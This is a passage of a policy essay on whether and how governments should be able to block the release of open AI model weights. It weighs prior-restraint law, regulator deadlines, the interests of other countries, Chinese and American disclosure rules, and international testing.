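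If weights are speech, a rule that forbids publishing them without a licence is a prior restraint, which American courts view with great suspicion. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and that a court must promptly review the decision. Those conditions would make it hard for a federal agency to withhold every model whose safety is uncertain. A narrow rule for models that have failed a specific test for severe harm would be easier to defend. A company's own decision to withhold its weights doesn't raise this problem, because the First Amendment restricts the government.

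A deadline for the regulator would be a good idea even if weights are not speech. If developers had to wait for the regulator's reply before releasing a model, officials could ban it by never replying. But if silence meant approval, an understaffed office could let a dangerous model through by accident. The regulator could instead have a fixed period to reply, such as 60 days, and need a court's permission to extend it.

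#### People outside the country

Open weights can cause harm in any country, but a national regulator answers only to its own. People in other countries also lose when that regulator blocks a release. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that America could "turn off the switch" on the AI other economies depend on, according to National Law Review. Most governments and universities will never be able to build frontier models themselves and will build on open ones, according to another Just Security article.

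China's system gives foreigners even less information. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese rules require companies to tell the authorities, but not the public, about serious cybersecurity incidents. He adds that American federal law has no comprehensive public disclosure requirement either. Z.AI kept a public list of the vulnerabilities its GLM-5.3 model had found, then removed it and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

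An international body would represent more of the people at risk. China says the United Nations should have the main role in governing AI, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). But a body that can stop a release would need the consent of the United States and China, and neither seems likely to let it overrule them soon. If the body required unanimity, one country could block any decision.

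Such a body could still agree on tests and share results. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 suggests that a few testing institutes can do this quickly without a treaty.

For now, developers should decide whether to release the weights of most models, but a national regulator should have the power to block those that cross a published threshold for catastrophic harm. An independent evaluator should test the model first, and the regulator should have to explain any decision to ignore the findings. Before allowing a release, the regulator should share the results with foreign testing institutes and give them time to respond. The institutes could not veto the release, but they could point out a danger the regulator missed and warn their own governments while the weights were still private.
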